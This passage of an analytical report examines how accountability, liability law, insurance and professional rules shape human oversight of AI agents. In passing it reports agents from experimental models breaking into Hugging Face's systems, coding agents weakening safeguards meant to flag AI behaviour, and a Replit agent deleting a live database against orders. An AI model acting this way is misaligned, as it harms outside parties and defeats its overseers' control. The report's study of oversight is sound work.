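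The reasons people gave for interrupting only partly support Anthropic's view. In about 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct or inform the agent in only about three turns out of 100, and few of those corrections may prevent harm. Some of the rise in automatic approval might also occur because cautious people stop using the agent before they reach 750 sessions, rather than because individuals start approving more.

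Monitoring also works only if the person supervising pays attention, and Uber's safety driver looked away with only one car to supervise. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

However, programmers can often safely leave an agent unwatched, because they can test its code an hour later and discard it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its developer platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A missile strike can't be undone, so a method of supervision that works well for most programming could fail badly in targeting.

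Kai makes an exception for work that affects other teams. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each step. We would expect this if professional accountability made him more careful, since his colleagues would know a bad review was his. But he may also be careful because he can't easily undo a mistake that other people have already acted on.

Anthropic's data cover only its own products, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on its platform. Tests make mistakes in code unusually easy to find, so lawyers or doctors might supervise agents differently. Claude classified the sessions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company's estimate that 73% of actions had a human in the loop is probably too high.

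There is less independent evidence. Anthropic cites two studies from 2025. A survey by Pan and colleagues found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people, and a study by Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. Both fit Anthropic's data, but neither shows whether people who approve fewer actions themselves still catch the serious mistakes.

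### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI measures something different, which is how often its agents complete research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the company's November estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
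| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that better agents may not account for the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

These figures don't show how much permission the agents had. Researchers who step in because an agent is stuck do so to make the work succeed, not because they are accountable for it, and they will need to do so less as agents improve. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its researchers, like Claude Code's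 users, seem to make the large decisions themselves and leave the small ones to agents.

### Companies that brought people back

Amazon is the best-known company reported to have tightened human approval after failures involving AI. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour disruption to one of the company's cloud services in December. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had broader access than intended, and said the same could have happened with any tool. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

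In March the newspaper reported that, after a series of outages in Amazon's online shop, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed this account of the outages, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI.

Business Insider described broader rules, planned to last 90 days, that required two people to review changes to about 335 of the most important systems in Amazon's store. It isn't publicly clear whether Amazon kept any of these rules after June, so the case shows at most a temporary return to human review.

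The reported sign-off rule fits the idea that blame keeps people involved, since it makes a named senior engineer answerable for each change. But outages also reduce Amazon's sales, so the company had reason to add reviewers even if nobody feared for their job. Whether the rule gave senior engineers real control would depend on their workload. If agents help junior staff make twice as many code changes and the number of senior engineers stays the same, the senior engineers have half as much time to review each change.

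Other companies have restored human staff without giving up automation. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. But later that year Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs after a union challenged it at a workplace tribunal in 2025. The bank had said a new voice bot was reducing calls, but the union said calls were increasing. The pressure on the bank came from workers defending their jobs rather than from customers the bot had harmed.

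Public embarrassment can also lead a company to restrict an agent instead of restoring human oversight. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, an American software company, deleted a customer's live database even though he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. Blocking an agent's access to the live database prevents it from deleting the data, even if its user approves every prompt without reading it.

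### After agents entered other companies' systems

The most serious failures of 2026 happened while AI companies were testing their own models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests, but the consequences have been clearest for OpenAI.

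After the attack, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and restricted internet access during model development, according to EconoTimes. Its researchers' work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to the aftermath of the attack and partly to new hires and staff who moved from other work.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents in at least 80 undisclosed incidents (Mills (2026), *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). It also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News (2026), *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*) and of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The same day, OpenAI announced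 that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release.

The complaint rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. If that is true, the company knowingly accepted the risk, and there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

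California is suing OpenAI's foundation and its business, but no named employees. The suit also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in the state's courts that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later. For now, the pressure falls on the organisation, which can change how it tests models, and no operator serves as a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

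The response has mostly been more monitoring, tighter limits and outside scrutiny, rather than having a person approve each action. With hundreds of agents working for days, approving each action would have been impractical. Monitoring also has weaknesses. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face did not noticeably slow the handover of work to agents. Three months later, OpenAI's agents were completing about twice as large a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided as in March.

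## Liability, insurance and professional rules for AI agents

A company that uses an AI agent can pay people to check what the agent does, or it can let the agent act and compensate anyone harmed by its mistakes. Most of the law that applies to agents lets the company choose. Which option is cheaper depends on how large the claims are and whether requiring a person's approval would reduce them.

### An airline's chatbot and a hiring program

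In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

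In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decision does not bind other courts.

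An employee's approval would probably not have changed who paid, because the airline would also have been responsible for a clerk who read the wrong answer and sent it anyway. But regular checks might have helped the airline argue that it had taken reasonable care.

But checking every answer could easily cost more than paying for mistakes. Suppose a check costs $2 and catches every error. Checking saves money only if more than one answer in about 400 would otherwise cost the airline $812. If reviewers catch just 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, checking saves money only if more than one answer in 55 contains such an error.

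Much more money is at stake in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. American discrimination law also covers an employer's "agent", which here means anyone acting on the employer's behalf, with or without AI.

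In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. In 2025 she allowed older applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

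A recruiter's approval could matter more in Workday's case than a clerk's would have in Air Canada's. Workday's HiredScore product recommends candidates to recruiters, who make the decision. Chang argues that Workday is the employer's agent if recruiters almost never overrule the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one input among several. A vendor's own advertising could help prove that recruiters almost never overrule it, for example if the vendor promises to cut the time they spend on screening.

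Under that test, human involvement protects the vendor only if the human has real control, so nominal approval is not enough. In Elish's cases, by contrast, operators protected the technology even when they had little control over it. But no court has yet applied Chang's test to a product that only makes recommendations. The company that loses in court may also not be the one that pays, because vendors and employers can agree by contract who will bear the cost of a lawsuit.

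### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts connects the law to IBM's slogan, reasoning that if computers can't be held accountable, the people and organisations behind them must be.

AB 316 may change few verdicts. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with this defence, and cites Air Canada as one that tried. It quotes a news report that the airline called its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but the phrase comes from Rivers's summary of the airline's argument.

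Business groups feared that the bill would also keep out relevant evidence about what an AI system had done. Legislators amended it to make clear that a company may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

This makes approval useful to the company. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after one of the customer's employees has clicked "approve". AB 316 stops the developer from blaming the agent but not from blaming the employee, who could become a moral crumple zone. The developer could also use Matthias's argument that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, but a developer who has warned customers about accidental deletions would find that argument hard to make.

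### European product liability, and a directive that failed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

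The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The effect of human approval on a manufacturer's liability depends on who gives it. If a defective medical agent recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse approves it, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, because another person's mistake does not reduce its liability to the victim. If the patient approved the dose himself, a court that finds him at fault may reduce or refuse compensation.

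Makers of consumer agents therefore have a reason to ask customers to approve risky steps, whether or not the customers understand them. This incentive would weaken if courts decided that people predictably click "approve" without reading and that a safe product must take this into account.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover money an agent loses, and that JPMorgan makes customers bear its own agent's losses. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not use the directive against OpenAI for the July attack.

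The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered more. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), both businesses and individuals could have claimed under it for any damage that national law recognises. Claimants would have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports.

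The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) made rules of proof easier for victims, but a recital, or explanatory paragraph, excluded cases where AI only gave advice and a person then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that victims could trace such harm to the person in the ordinary way. But a company could have used this exception to avoid the easier rules by having an employee assess the AI's advice and act on it.

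Some members of the European Parliament want liability rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, has called for a law that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, has objected that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

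| Case or rule | Who pays | What human approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | The airline | Little, though checks may help to show reasonable care |
| Mobley | Undecided, but possibly Workday | Real review might protect Workday, while a rubber stamp should not |
| AB 316 | Whoever is liable under ordinary law | The company can blame the person who approved |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, or sometimes an importer or seller | Nothing if a third party approved, but the victim's own approval may reduce the payment |
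| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault | Victims could have lost the easier rules of proof |

### Rules that require a person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, regardless of who would pay for a mistake. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the Act with this year's amendments.

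This comes close to requiring meaningful human control, but it rarely requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though legislators can waive this for police and border control.

None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most programming agents will fall outside these categories, and the Act exempts military systems altogether.

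For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies partly on a voluntary code of practice. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, explains that developers who sign must decide who in the company oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks the risk of large-scale harm. This requirement gives a regulator someone to question, but it doesn't make anyone approve an agent's actions.

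Some professions are stricter and directly ban nominal approval. An American engineer who seals building plans must generally have supervised the work, and licensing boards can punish engineers who merely stamp somebody else's drawings. This rule would keep an engineer involved even if software designed safer buildings than engineers do, at least until legislators changed it.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

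A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. AI tools sometimes invent court cases, but a lawyer can usually catch this within minutes by looking the case up. Unlike the Australian commander, the lawyer has time, independent information and full power to remove the citation. If personal accountability makes people check a machine's work, it should do so here.

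In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case of its kind, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking it. Six of the cases the brief cited did not exist. In June 2023 a judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Courts have since imposed harsher penalties. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring others. That September, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were invented. Fines and costs in a later Oregon case came to about $110,000.

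The number of cases rose anyway. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions from around the world that deal with material that AI invented. It held about 120 decisions in May 2025, about 500 by early November and more than 1,000 by the following spring.

These totals don't prove that penalties are useless, because lawyers were using AI more, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for fake citations. Many of the people caught were representing themselves, so they had no licence to lose. But the total roughly quadrupled in less than six months, and the use of AI in court documents is unlikely to have grown that fast. Unless better detection explains most of the increase, the rate of errors did not fall much. Researchers could measure the change in that rate by checking random samples of court filings from before and after a court raised its penalties.

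The cases disprove the claim that professionals will check a brief simply because they must sign it and could damage their careers. A human was responsible for each brief, as the rules required, and had real power over its contents but did not use it.

### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

Insurers could require human approval without waiting for a legislature, by refusing to cover companies that don't have it. So far, many have preferred to avoid AI risks altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

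Neither exclusion makes an exception for work that a person has approved, so a company can't restore its cover simply by having an employee sign off on what the AI produces. Its lawyers might argue that a loss arose from the employee's judgment rather than from the AI. Otherwise the company has to buy special cover, bear the risk itself or stop using AI for that task.

Specialist insurers do offer cover, but their conditions mostly concern the system's performance. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI model first and pays for certain losses if the model later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, certifies agents against its own standard and has them tested repeatedly. A company that wants this cover may benefit more from spending on tests than on people who approve each action.

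Insurers particularly fear a fault in one widely used model that harms thousands of customers at once. Human reviewers would reduce that danger only if they caught mistakes that the automated checks missed. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a standard formula from research on software failures to show why this matters:

chance of an undetected flaw = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

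*b* is the chance that whoever does a task makes a mistake, and *t* is the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from task to task. E is the average over all tasks, and Cov, the covariance, measures whether the doer and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose each fails 10% of the time on average. A mistake then gets through in 1% of tasks if their failures are unrelated, but in 10% if both always fail on the same tenth of tasks and never on the others.

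Ghanem suspects that AI models with similar training share blind spots in this way when they write, defend and test software, though nobody has yet measured this across all three jobs. He adds that a person who reads the AI's assessment before forming a view is not an independent check either. An insurer could plant known flaws, measure how many the reviewers caught, and charge less where they caught many. Unlike a policy that only required a signature, this discount would reward real control.

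### The British call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use that position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

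The proposal is not yet binding. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. His main worry was losing control of AI rather than having nobody to blame, so the proposal is weak evidence of accountability pressure.

However, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the binding limits on fully automated decisions that the country had inherited from the EU, except where the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for a human to review a significant decision afterwards. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if it lacked "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation can't avoid these safeguards just by having a clerk sign off.

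### How agents differ from weapons

| | Civilian AI agents | Autonomous weapons and targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| Injured parties who can sue | Customers, workers and other companies often can | Victims abroad rarely can |
| Secrecy | Companies hide incidents, but courts can order them to disclose evidence | Governments classify most records |
| Rivalry | Competitors put pressure on each other, but one regulator can restrain them all | No regulator can restrain the enemy |
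| Speed | Many tasks can wait for a person, though stopping a cyberattack may not | Some attacks allow only seconds, while others take weeks to plan |
| Number of decisions | Often thousands a day | Usually fewer, though the first day of the Iran war brought more than 1,000 strikes |
| Ability to compensate | Companies can repay lost money | States can afford to pay, but nothing undoes a death |

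American law shows how large the difference in the first row can be. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but not over wartime combat or injuries suffered abroad. The families of the children killed in Minab therefore can't use it, whereas Moffatt could take an airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

Companies that use agents are therefore more likely than armies to be held responsible for mistakes, but they may still not want people to approve each action. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day would need a large staff of reviewers, and repaying customers for the occasional mistake is cheaper. Armies make fewer decisions, with much worse consequences, so they have more reason to check each one but face less outside pressure to do it.

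Ghanem proposes five criteria for how much autonomy to give an AI system: how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how urgent the action is, how easily someone could verify it, and whether an adversary might interfere. The victim's ability to sue also matters, because it determines whether the company or someone else bears the cost.

Pressure for real human control should be strongest where decisions are few, errors are expensive and hard to reverse, and the victims can sue. When a bank's agent makes $2 million payments, a $100 human review of each one is worth the money if it prevents even one wrong payment in 20,000. Surgery and bridge design also fit this description, and professional rules already require a qualified person to take responsibility for them.

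The pressure should be weak for customer service and routine programming, where mistakes are usually easy to fix, and for tasks where a person would add little but delay. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Finding a flaw harms nobody, so there is little reason to make a person approve each search.

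Weak accountability pressure is more dangerous when the harm is serious but hard for the victims to see. Rejected job applicants seldom learn how a program ranked them, so most will never sue. An intelligence agency that uses AI agents to break into foreign computers is a more extreme case. It works in secret against rivals who may be automating too, and its victims may never discover who attacked them. The pressure on the agency is probably at least as weak as it is on an army, even though the agency's agents are software.
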